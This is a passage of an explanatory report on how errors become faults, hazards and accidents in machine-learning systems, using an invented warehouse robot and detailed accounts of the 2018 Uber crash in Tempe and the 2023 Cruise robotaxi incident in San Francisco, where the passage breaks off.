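# Unknown unknowns in safety-critical AI systems: how errors become faults, hazards and accidents

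## Errors, faults, hazards and accidents: the terms

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. Examples include an aircraft's autopilot and the software that brakes a driverless car. Engineers make such systems safe largely by listing the ways they could do harm, estimating how likely and severe each one is, and building a safeguard against it. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) puts this hazard analysis first, and the safety requirements, design and tests all follow from it.

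A cause that nobody put on the list therefore gets no safeguard and no test. Engineers call it an unknown unknown. The phrase became famous in 2002, when Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, used it at a news briefing, but Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) note that engineers already knew it in the 1950s. Artificial intelligence introduces new unknown unknowns because machine-learning systems often work in environments that nobody can describe completely, and nobody has fully specified their behavior there.

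### A robot in a warehouse

In an invented example, a company builds a wheeled robot that carries crates through the aisles of a warehouse. A camera on the robot points ahead, and an object detector marks the people in each image. The detector is a program trained on many thousands of labelled photographs. If the detector marks a person in the robot's path, the robot brakes.

The engineer who planned the photographs asked for people standing, walking and pushing trolleys, but not crouching, which warehouse workers have to do to reach the bottom shelf. Her omission was an *error*, meaning a mistake or omission by people or organisations that puts a fault into a system. Her manager also made an error by approving the plan without showing it to anyone who had worked in a warehouse.

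A *fault* is a defect in requirements, data, model, code, procedure or organisation, and it can remain there for years. The fault they left behind is a set of photographs with no crouching people in it and a detector that cannot pick them out. It remains for eight months because the goods on the bottom shelves seldom sell, so people rarely crouch to reach them.

Then a worker crouches in the robot's path. The detector does not mark him, which is a *wrong output*, and the robot does not brake, which is a *failure*, an event in which the system's behaviour departs from what it should do. The robot is now rolling towards a person, and nothing in it will stop it. This is a *hazard*, a state of the system that leads to an accident if certain conditions hold in its surroundings. Here the condition is that the worker stays where he is. He has his back to the aisle and does not move, so the robot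 hits him and breaks his wrist. This is an *accident*, an unintended event that does harm.

Other people close to these events had no part in choosing the photographs. The *operator* is the person who supervises a system in use, on site or remotely. Here she is a shift supervisor with twelve robots on a screen. The *operating company* is the firm that runs the system, here a logistics business that rents the robots from their builder.

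The example is deliberately easy. The National Academies say a warehouse device's environment can be reasonably predictable, and contrast the device with a self-driving car.

### Two meanings of "error"

Much of the engineering literature uses these words in another order. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) uses the sequence fault, error, failure, in a vocabulary that grew from the work of a joint committee formed in 1980. A failure occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, so identifying one requires somebody to decide, usually afterwards, where the cause lay. In the warehouse, the error in this sense would be the entry in the robot's memory that reads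 "path clear" while a man crouches in the path.

The sequence of fault, error and failure also repeats. A component's failure is a fault for the larger system around it. For example, when the detector fails, the braking software receives a bad input. *Facing Up to Faults*, a set of lecture slides by Randell (2004), who co-wrote the taxonomy, draws the sequence with no beginning or end and labels each failure an event, each fault a cause and each error a state.

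In the rival usage, a person makes an error, and the error causes a fault. *Recording problems (incident count metrics)*, a software measurement text that follows an IEEE standard, treats a fault as the encoding of a human error. One error can cause several faults. For example, a developer who misunderstands a requirement may produce a faulty design, which may then lead to wrong code and wrong instructions in the user manual. The joint vocabulary standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, as the software vendor Squoring quotes it, also defines "error" as a human action with an incorrect result, "such as software containing a fault".

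Definitions vary between sources and even within a single glossary. A 1990 IEEE glossary, reproduced by The IT Law Wiki, gives "error" four meanings: a gap between a computed value and the correct one, a wrong step in a program, a wrong result, and a human action that produces a wrong result. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) report in *STEAM & MoSAFE* that ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for malfunctions, uses the word for the gap between values. A University of Washington teaching slide, *Other definitions*, swaps the labels again.

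| What happens | Avižienis and colleagues | University of Washington | Usage from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person gets something wrong | mistake or bad decision | error | error |
| A defect lies in the system | fault | defect | fault |
| The system enters a wrong internal state | error | fault | wrong internal state (wrong output, if a model produced it) |
| Behaviour departs from what it should be | failure | failure | failure |

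The rows of the table can be combined with little adjustment. Avižienis and colleagues start their sequence at the defect, but they also explain its origin. Human developers are part of a system's "development environment" and introduce faults into the system, either through mistakes they are unaware of or through deliberate bad decisions, often made to save money or preserve performance. The taxonomy also allows the sequence to pass from one system to another through the *creation* of a system. On that reading, the engineer's omission is a failure of the organisation that builds robots, and it leaves a fault in the robot. Placing the human error first and the wrong internal state in the middle gives a single sequence: error, fault, wrong internal state, failure, hazard, accident.

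Only the word "error" has conflicting meanings. From here on, "error" means a mistake or omission by people or organisations, and "wrong output" means a model's mistaken prediction. The one exception is the term "confident error", explained below.

Faults that come from bad decisions are more interesting for the study of unknown causes, because people can know about a decision without knowing that it is a fault. For example, a builder might leave out a second sensor to save money. Avižienis and colleagues observe that people often recognise a deliberate fault of this kind only after the system has misbehaved.

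### Where the progression can stop

A fault does not always cause harm. The gap in the robot's photographs stays dormant as long as nobody crouches in front of the robot. Avižienis and colleagues note that the length of dormancy varies greatly with the fault and with how people use the system. They describe most of the development faults that remain in large, complex software as elusive, meaning that they become active only under intricate combinations of internal state and outside requests, which occur rarely and are hard to reproduce. Eight months without an incident therefore don't show whether a robot has no fault or a dormant one.

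A wrong internal state may also disappear before it affects behaviour. The system may never use the wrong value, or may overwrite it. Redundancy, intended or not, can also catch it. For example, the robot's camera delivers many images a second, so a person missed in one may be detected in the next. Czarnecki and Kuwajima analyse this for cars. A single missed detection may cause a brief lack of braking, which the car can make up for by braking harder a moment later. But if the detector keeps missing the obstacle throughout the approach, too little distance will remain to stop, however hard the car brakes. They therefore propose describing dangerous behaviour by patterns over time, such as the total time for which a detector misses an obstacle during one approach. An average score over separate photographs would hide such a pattern, particularly for the crouching worker, whom the detector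 would probably miss in every image because his posture stays the same.

Some failures create no hazard. Suppose the robot is supposed to slow down whenever a person is in view, but it passes a worker crouching behind a steel fence at full speed. The robot has failed, but the fence prevents it from reaching the worker.

A hazard may pass without harm. A worker may hear the robot's wheels and step aside, or an operator may press the stop button. In one example from Czarnecki and Kuwajima, a car fails to brake for a stopped vehicle ahead, but the other driver pulls away in time to avoid a collision. Whether harm follows depends on the surroundings as much as on the machine, which is why *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) locates hazards in the combination of a system's requirements and its environment. To find the robot's hazards, analysts have to describe the aisles, the shelves and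 what people do there, because examining the robot alone won't reveal them. If the description omits a posture that people adopt, the hazard analysis will omit it too.

Standards for road vehicles divide the last part of this progression slightly differently. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) collects the definitions. In ISO 26262, a hazard is a potential source of harm, meaning physical injury to people, that stems from malfunctioning behaviour. A "hazardous event" is the hazard combined with the situation on the road. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, uses the term "loss", which also covers damage to property, the environment and animals. This term is the closest to "accident" as used here.

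Some safety researchers reject chain models of accidents altogether. The progression also simplifies by tracing each failure to a single fault. Avižienis and colleagues themselves note that later examination often traces a failure to several coexisting faults. The photographs, the missing second sensor and a screen on which one supervisor had to watch twelve robots all contributed to the worker's wrist injury.

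### Hazards with nothing broken

According to *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022), engineers used to assure the safety of electronic systems by considering malfunctions caused by random hardware failures or by design mistakes, such as software bugs. They could model how each component fails and trace how the effects spread. Koopman and Widen find that this approach, as it appears in ISO 26262, assumes a system will be safe if it perfectly implements its design intent.

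The assumption fails when the intent is incomplete. Suppose the written requirement for the robot was to brake for people "standing or walking", and the supplier delivered exactly that. Every part works and every test passes, but the robot still hits the crouching man.

A second standard for road vehicles, ISO 21448 (ISO, *Road vehicles*, 2022), covers this kind of case. It concerns the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which is the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. A *functional insufficiency* is a gap in the specification or a limit of performance that makes a system unsafe although nothing in it is broken. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives examples of both from an automated car. The specification may not fully define the distance to the vehicle in front, or may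 omit uncommon motorway signs. The radar's range or the computer's speed may limit performance.

Gaps in a specification are much harder to look for than limits of performance, because engineers can measure a radar's range but have no instrument for detecting a requirement that nobody wrote. *Risk Management Core* (2023) traces such gaps to missing knowledge of the behaviour that the surroundings require. It notes that ISO 21448 gives general guidelines for identifying limits of performance but refers to no method for identifying gaps in specification.

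Whether a functional insufficiency is a fault depends on the definition of "fault". The British standards body BSI presents ISO 21448 as covering hazardous behaviour "in the absence of faults", which makes sense if a fault is a departure from the specification. Avižienis and colleagues instead judge failure against what the system is for, so they count an inadequate specification as a specification fault. People may recognise such an event as a failure only afterwards, by its effects. On the broad definition of "fault" adopted here, the missing word "crouching" is both a fault and a functional insufficiency. A performance limit can be an insufficiency without being a fault. For example, a camera that resolves a person at five metres, as its maker promised, has no defect, but it is insufficient on a robot that needs six metres to stop.

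A *triggering condition* is a feature of a situation that activates a fault or a functional insufficiency. Czarnecki and Kuwajima use the term for both the object that the detector misses and anything else that contributes to the miss, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance. For the robot, the triggering condition is a crouching person, or perhaps only a crouching person in a grey jacket under a dim lamp. ISO 21448 ties the term to "hazardous behaviour". *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) points out that this is circular, because the standard explains hazardous behaviour by functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, and explains both of those by hazardous behaviour. The circularity probably matters little where engineers already agree on what is dangerous, but the definitions don't help them with behaviour they have not yet thought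 of as dangerous.

Koopman and Widen give the real example of robotaxis in San Francisco that stopped where they were when they met a situation they could not handle safely. Stopping is a sensible response to the risk of a crash, but some of the cars got in the way of emergency crews. Reported cases of interference with those crews rose from at least 55 to 74. None definitively led to injury, and Koopman and Widen note that existing terminology does not primarily address this kind of loss.

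### What a learned component changes

An ordinary component has a written specification that a reviewer can check for gaps. Someone who reads "brake for people standing or walking" may ask about people who kneel. For a learned component, the National Academies explain, the specification is the set of training examples. To find the same gap in a folder of 200,000 photographs, a reviewer would have to notice that none of them shows a person kneeling.

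Such a specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Safety then depends on a kind of smoothness. When an input lies between two training examples, the component's response should lie between the right responses to those two. The National Academies call this inherently difficult for some learning algorithms. In the warehouse, it is also unclear whether a crouching body lies "between" a standing one and a walking one in any useful sense.

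Faults can thus lie in the data, and gaps are only one kind. Learning methods favour common cases at the expense of rare ones. They also pick up accidental regularities. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that used snow in the background as evidence for a bear. The people who label the images also make mistakes, and if they forget to draw a box around a person, the detector learns to treat that person as background. These faults are harder to repair than faults in ordinary code. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) stress in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* that these systems use numerical weights set by an optimisation procedure instead of explicit instructions, so engineers struggle to find the cause of a wrong output and cannot remove all such causes with a short patch.

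A learned component can also become more dangerous without being changed. Its *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which the system is designed to work, such as roads, weather and speeds for a car, or a dry floor and indoor lighting for the robot. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it receives in use. It can arise because the training data covered part of the domain badly, because they came from a simulator, or because rare cases become common. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system trained on patients at a university hospital and then used on military veterans or rural patients. In the warehouse, a manager could cause distribution shift by moving the best-selling goods to the bottom shelf. Workers who used to crouch in the robot's path once in eight months would then do so every hour, even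 though conditions were still within the operational design domain.

### Unknown to whom?

A *known unknown* is a question that the people responsible know they have not answered. For example, the robot's builders know they never measured the detector in dim light, so they can schedule a test. An *unknown unknown* is a hazard or cause that the people responsible have missed without knowing it. Crouching was an unknown unknown for the builders but not for the workers, who could have described it, so the term means little unless it is clear whose knowledge it refers to.

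Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, builds this relativity into his definition. A black swan, in his sense, is an extreme event that surprises someone, given what that person knows and believes. He separates events unknown to everybody from those that others know about, which he calls "unknown knowns", and both from events that people have considered and dismissed because the probability seemed negligible. The same accident in the warehouse could belong under any of these headings:

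- Nobody could have known. A new plastic wrapping scatters light in a way that no laboratory has yet observed, and it blinds the camera.
- Someone else knew. The shift supervisors have seen people crouch at the bottom shelves, another team in the same company has met the problem with an earlier model, or a published study has measured how badly such detectors do on unusual postures.
- The builders knew and thought it negligible. An engineer raised crouching at a review, the team guessed that it would happen in front of a robot once in ten years, and they struck it off the list.

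Only the wrapping is an "unknown unknown" in Aven's sense. This report uses the term more broadly, to include things that someone else knew but the people responsible had missed. It still excludes the cause that the team struck off, because the team had identified that cause but estimated it wrongly.

The heading a cause falls under determines what the builders should have done differently. They would have learned about the crouching if they had spent an afternoon with the shift supervisors, and they would have corrected the bad estimate if they had used data from use. Neither step would have revealed the wrapping. The builders can guard against a cause of that kind only with measures that work whatever the cause is, such as a low top speed or a soft bumper.

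Real accidents are harder to sort this way than invented ones. Rueß and Burton accept that open environments contain previously unknown "or even unknowable" conditions, but showing that a particular cause was unknowable would require searching everything people knew at the time. A single dated document is enough to show that someone knew about it. The date matters because once the builders have received a written report of a near miss, a later accident of the same kind is no longer an unknown unknown to them. Hindsight makes almost anything look obvious, so test logs, messages and papers from before the accident are better evidence than what people say afterwards.

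Machine-learning researchers use "unknown unknown" differently, to mean a wrong output to which a model assigns high confidence. This report calls that a *confident error*. Many models return a confidence figure with each answer, so the detector might report "path clear" with a confidence of 98 per cent. If such figures are well calibrated, answers given at 70 per cent are right 70 per cent of the time, but Hendrycks and colleagues note that models are often overconfident. Designers can use low confidence to trigger caution. When a vehicle's vision system cannot identify an object a hundred metres ahead, for example, the National Academies would have the vehicle slow down and move closer until it can. A confident error does not trigger such precautions because the model's reported confidence is high.

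The safety engineer's term describes what people have missed, while the machine-learning term describes a number that a model returns, so a system can have one problem without the other. If the builders test the detector on crouching people, see "path clear" at 98 per cent, and fit a laser scanner, the detector still makes the confident error, but it is no longer an unknown unknown because the builders know about it. If the detector instead returns 55 per cent, the robot creeps past each crouching worker, and no one reads the logs, the builders have an unknown unknown without a confident error.

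One remedy is a novelty detector, a component that raises an alarm when an input is unlike anything in the training data. According to the National Academies, it will never be perfect, because a network learns to represent only the features that its training task required. If a new kind of object differs from the old ones in some other feature, the network cannot detect the difference. Novelty detectors are also hard to test, because engineers would normally train on any novel examples they collect. They can hold some back for the test, but the result is valid only if those examples resemble the novelties that the system will encounter in use, which nobody can check beforehand. The National Academies recommend that a separate team specify the test data. This helps if someone on that team has worked in the kind of place where the system will be used, such as a warehouse.

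## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car under computer control struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's self-driving division had added its own sensors and driving software. The software did not account for people crossing a road away from a marked pedestrian crossing. This gap resembles the missing photographs of crouching workers in the warehouse, except that Uber was training its operators to watch for such people.

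The US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's records. The NTSB is an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents to find their causes and does not assign blame.

### The last six seconds

The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route, and the software had been driving for about 19 minutes. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The road was dry and lit by street lamps, and the speed limit was 45 mph. Herzberg was crossing from the central median, where a decorative brick pattern looked like a footpath. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet to the north.

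The car carried radars, cameras and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. From their data the software labelled each object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other", and then predicted its path. It gave Herzberg these labels and paths:

| Seconds before impact | Speed of the car (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | other | standing still |
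| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | vehicle and other, alternating | standing still and along the left lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, directly ahead |

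At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her on the right. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software detected an imminent collision. It then withheld braking for one second. At 0.2 seconds it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown.

Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before it. She began to steer left 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and she braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed by a few miles per hour on the approach, mainly for a right turn at the next junction.

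### How the software lost her path

The software predicted an object's path from its "goal" and its tracking history. The goal was the usual behaviour of objects with the same label, such as driving along the lane, which was normally the goal for a vehicle in a traffic lane. The tracking history was the list of places where the sensors had already detected the object, which showed its speed and direction.

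Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its tracking history and treated it as new. A single position gives no speed or direction, so the software usually predicted that a newly labelled object would stay where it was. If the label then stayed the same, the software applied the goal and predicted that Herzberg would travel along the left lane like a car or a cyclist. The software never assigned a goal to an object labelled "other", and treated it as an obstacle only if it was already in the car's path.

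Neither prediction described a person walking across the road. The sensors detected Herzberg as she moved from the left-turn lanes into the path of the car, and her successive positions would have shown where she was heading. But each time the system changed its label for her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path.

The victim might have survived if the software had consistently labelled her as a pedestrian. The software gave pedestrians no goal of crossing away from a crosswalk, but it could still predict such a crossing from a person's measured speed if it kept labelling them as a pedestrian. It therefore took a combination of an unstable label, a rule that discarded tracking history, and a missing goal to cause the accident.

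It is less clear why the software never used the label "pedestrian". The factual part of the NTSB's main report and the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a shorter document on the software, both attribute this to the absence of a crosswalk. The main report's analysis instead states that the software could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of jaywalking, and it describes classification as difficult for any such system. The second explanation seems more likely, because the software could predict the paths of pedestrians away from crosswalks, which would have been useless if it could never label anyone there as a pedestrian.

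### Why the car did not brake

Uber's engineers defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require deceleration above 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) or jerk (how quickly the deceleration changes) above 5 metres per second cubed. Tempe police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that stretch of road.

In an emergency, the software began a one-second period that Uber called action suppression. It withheld braking while it checked whether the danger was real and calculated another path, or while the operator took over. Uber told the NTSB that it feared false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The car gave the operator no sound or light signal when the period began.

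If the danger remained after that second, the software braked up to its limits, but only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It would not brake hard merely to make a collision less severe, because the design left such situations to the operator. The NTSB gives no separate reason for this rule, though the fear of false alarms probably motivated it too.

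By the time the software registered the emergency, its braking limits alone prevented it from avoiding the collision. With jerk limited to 5 metres per second cubed, the brakes take 1.4 seconds to reach the deceleration limit of 7 metres per second squared. Only 1.2 seconds remained and, based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 73 feet from the point of impact. A rough calculation suggests that braking immediately within these limits would have lowered the impact speed from 39 mph to about 35. After the crash, Uber raised the jerk limit to 20 metres per second cubed. With that limit and no delay, the same calculation gives an impact at about 23 mph, with roughly a third of the actual impact's energy. Allowing the software to brake to soften a crash could therefore have made a large difference, but only if the brakes could also come on faster.

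The NTSB accepts that a short delay may be reasonable in a system still under development, where false alarms are expected. It objects to combining the delay with a design that did not brake for a collision the car could no longer avoid.

### Who knew about each step

The crash fits the progression from error to accident, but different people knew about different parts of it.

| Step | What it was in Tempe | Who knew beforehand |
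|---|---|---|
| Error | Designers gave pedestrians no goal of crossing away from a crosswalk, and made the software drop an object's history when its label changed | The designers knew their own rules, but perhaps not what the rules would do together |
| Fault | The software could not predict the path of a crossing person whose label kept changing | Nobody, as far as the evidence goes |
| Triggering condition | A person pushed a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk | Operators and their trainers knew that people crossed this way |
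| Hazard | The car was travelling at about 44 mph, and neither the software nor the operator was going to stop it for a person crossing ahead | Managers knew that some operators used phones while driving |
| Accident | The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph | Nobody could have known the time and place |

The wrong outputs were the labels and predicted paths, and the failure was that the car kept going. The hazard had probably existed about 23 minutes earlier, on the first lap, when Vasquez looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. No one was crossing in front of the car then, so there was no accident.

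Uber must have known that people crossed roads between crosswalks. Its training course used motorised dummies to teach operators to look out for jaywalkers. Vasquez and other operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and the fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. The city knew too, since four signs on the median told people not to cross there. In Aven's classification, this was a risk known to someone else, in this case people at the same company. Even the designers had probably not overlooked these pedestrians entirely, because their software could sometimes predict such a crossing from a person's speed.

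The effect of changing labels on path prediction is a better candidate for an unknown unknown. The NTSB cites no test result, message or earlier incident in which anyone at Uber noticed it. The fleet's accident record would not have revealed it either. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, test cars under computer control were involved in 37 crashes and incidents. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, and no test car hit a pedestrian.

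This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the NTSB mentions that Uber had already planned various technical changes before the crash but does not list them. If one of them was to keep an object's history when its label changed, somebody had already found the fault. A dated engineering record could show whether anyone had, but the two NTSB documents contain none.

The one-second delay and the braking limits were deliberate, like the warehouse robot's missing second sensor, so they were never unknown to their designers.

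Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" in a statement added to the NTSB's report. He pointed out that most pedestrian deaths happen in the dark and away from junctions, and that people who supervise reliable automation relax their attention. These are good grounds for predicting that a test car would sooner or later meet a pedestrian at night while its operator was looking elsewhere, but they would not have helped an engineer find the rule about tracking history. Uber could have protected Herzberg without finding that rule, with a safeguard that worked even when the software failed for a reason nobody had thought of.

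### The missing safeguards

The Volvo came from the factory with City Safety, a system that warned the driver of an impending collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist and braked if the driver did not respond. City Safety switched off whenever Uber's software took control. Uber and Volvo told investigators that the two systems could not run together because their radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals. The brakes also had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

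The companies solved these technical problems after the crash. Uber moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on when each system would have priority. When testing resumed in December 2018, nine months after Herzberg's death, City Safety stayed on. According to the NTSB, Uber's own software had been worse in some respects than the system it replaced, since it braked less hard and did not brake to make a crash less severe.

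Uber had also withdrawn the second operator. Until the autumn of 2017, two people rode in each test car. One watched the road from the driver's seat, and the other used a laptop to record unusual events. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording simpler, and it gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. The remaining operator occasionally had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and nobody sat beside her to notice if she stopped watching. Vasquez had started her training as the second person in the car and switched to working alone on 25 October 2017, less than five months before the crash.

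The last safeguard was supervision of the operators. Each car had a camera pointing at the driver's seat, but managers seldom watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. They still caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed a recording of Vasquez before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times under computer control and received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

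The operators' inattention was a known unknown for the managers. They knew that some operators used phones and could have used the recordings to find out how many, but they did not check systematically. The self-driving division had no safety department or formal safety plan, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, without experience in safety management. Nobody's sole job was to assess how much protection remained after Uber had switched off Volvo's automatic braking, removed the second operator and neglected the recordings.

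### What other braking systems would have done

Volvo simulated how City Safety would have responded, using the car's recorded position and speed and 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it. In 17 variations the car did not hit her, even when the driver did nothing, because braking gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph.

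These results may overstate the system's performance. Volvo ran the simulation itself and assumed that the sensors worked ideally. According to the NTSB, City Safety could avoid collisions with pedestrians or make them less severe at up to 43 mph, and could reduce the car's speed by up to 28 mph. The test car was going slightly faster than 43 mph when the simulated braking began, and slowing it to below 10 mph would require a reduction of more than 33 mph.

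Physical tests by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, give some independent support. Thatcham recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of Volvo and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. City Safety would therefore probably have prevented Herzberg's death, although the figure of 17 out of 20 is less certain.

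Uber ran a different simulation, feeding the sensor data from the crash into a September 2018 version of its software. This version kept an object's history when its label changed and could assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber reported that the software labelled Herzberg correctly at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than 4 seconds before the impact, which prevented the collision.

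It is not surprising that software revised after a crash handles that crash well, and the result is weak evidence of how the new version would handle a different unforeseen situation. But the result does help locate the fault, because the NTSB describes the input as the sensor data from the crash itself. The sensors had therefore collected enough information to save Herzberg, and the fault lay in how the software interpreted it.

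### The operator and the design that depended on her

The NTSB identifies the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. It lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against their inattention as contributing factors, and attributes all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also lists Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, with a level of methamphetamine in her blood that strongly indicated impairment, and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of the testing. The state required no application or safety plan from companies that tested with a person in the car.

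The evidence against Vasquez is strong. Records from the streaming service show that her account played a television programme for the whole trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, and she glanced there 23 times in the last three minutes. Herzberg becomes visible in the forward camera's footage only about two seconds before the impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same hour could see much further than the camera. In a police test, an officer driving the same car could make out a person in dark clothes with a bicycle from 637 feet away.

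The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would therefore have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. The estimate is cautious because it subtracts the time needed to stop from the time left before impact, and a braking car would have taken longer to reach her.

But Vasquez was supervising a car that drove itself, and Uber expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent. Even an alert operator might have waited a moment to see whether the car would slow down for the woman ahead, as it normally did for obstacles. The software did not help her judge when to intervene, because it did not alert her when it registered the emergency, and the alert it gave 0.2 seconds before impact came too late for anyone to use.

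Vasquez would probably have prevented the crash if she had been watching, and so would City Safety or the later software. But if Uber had merely replaced her, another operator would have sat alone in the same seat with the same unwatched camera. Uber rarely checked on its operators, yet it had already caught 18 people using phones, and researchers knew long before 2018 that people monitor automation poorly when it seldom fails. Vasquez's distraction explains why nobody stopped the car that night, but Uber's design is more useful for preventing similar accidents because it explains why one person's distraction was enough to kill someone. After the crash, Uber changed that design by putting two people back in each car and fitting a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds.

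Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber and charged her with negligent homicide, which carried a minimum of one year in prison, according to ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. If she completed probation, the conviction could become a misdemeanour. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that the prosecutor argued Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer replied that such a crash was only a matter of time because Uber had put her in the car without a second employee.

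Her lawyers also disputed what she had been looking at. They said the television show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she read a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee. She had earlier told the NTSB that her personal phone was in her purse, her work phone was on the passenger seat, and she was using the car's tablet, but the tablet's records show no such use. Because she pleaded guilty, her lawyers' account, in which Uber's own messages distracted her, was never tested at trial.

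## The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, 2023

Five and a half years after the Tempe crash, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the next lane, in the path of a robotaxi with nobody in the driver's seat. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and then drove on for about 20 feet with her underneath. She suffered severe injuries. The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors that had run a driverless taxi service in the city since September 2021.

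Cruise (2024) submitted two reports on the crash to a California regulator. In one, the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed what the car did, and in the other, the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise's staff knew and what they told the authorities. Cruise hired both firms, and the public copy of Exponent's analysis has many redactions. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged the two accounts into one timeline and drew harsher conclusions. He advises readers to assume that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light.

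### A collision in the next lane

At about 9.29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, the robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. When the light turned green, both cars accelerated across Market Street. On the far side, a woman stepped into the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and then stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

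The robotaxi's software had tracked her for 30 seconds before she stepped into the road and, unlike Uber's in Tempe, had labelled her a pedestrian. It correctly predicted that she would leave the car's lane before the car arrived, but the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still in the lane. Koopman thinks this may have broken California law, which requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down "or take any other action" needed for the pedestrian's safety. The breach is less certain because the law allows actions other than slowing down.

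To plan the robotaxi's route, the software predicted where each nearby person and vehicle would go and checked whether any of their paths conflicted with the robotaxi's. It did not check whether two other road users might collide with each other. About 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit the woman, the software's predictions for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but the planning software did not use this. The Nissan hit her 1.9 seconds later at about 21.7 mph, without braking. The robotaxi was travelling at 17.6 mph in the next lane. Its cameras recorded the impact, but its software still predicted that neither the woman nor the Nissan would enter its lane.

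The Nissan carried her on its hood and roof for 1.7 seconds while it swerved left and then right. During this time the robotaxi's software began to lose track of her, and from then on it detected her only intermittently. She landed in the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her. The software predicted a collision 0.41 seconds before impact and sent commands to brake and steer with 0.25 seconds left. By then it was responding to an unidentified object ahead. The robotaxi had slowed by only half a mile per hour when it hit her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel ran over her.

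### Why the car drove on

After any contact, Cruise's software estimated the severity of the collision, based partly on what the car had hit, and chose a response. The software treated everything except vehicles and other large objects as a vulnerable person, so losing the label "pedestrian" made no difference at this stage.

The estimate also depended on which side of the car had made contact, which the software inferred from the object's tracked position just before the impact. The woman was so close to the car that the lidar sensors could detect only one of her legs, which was bent up and out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, and wrongly registered a side impact.

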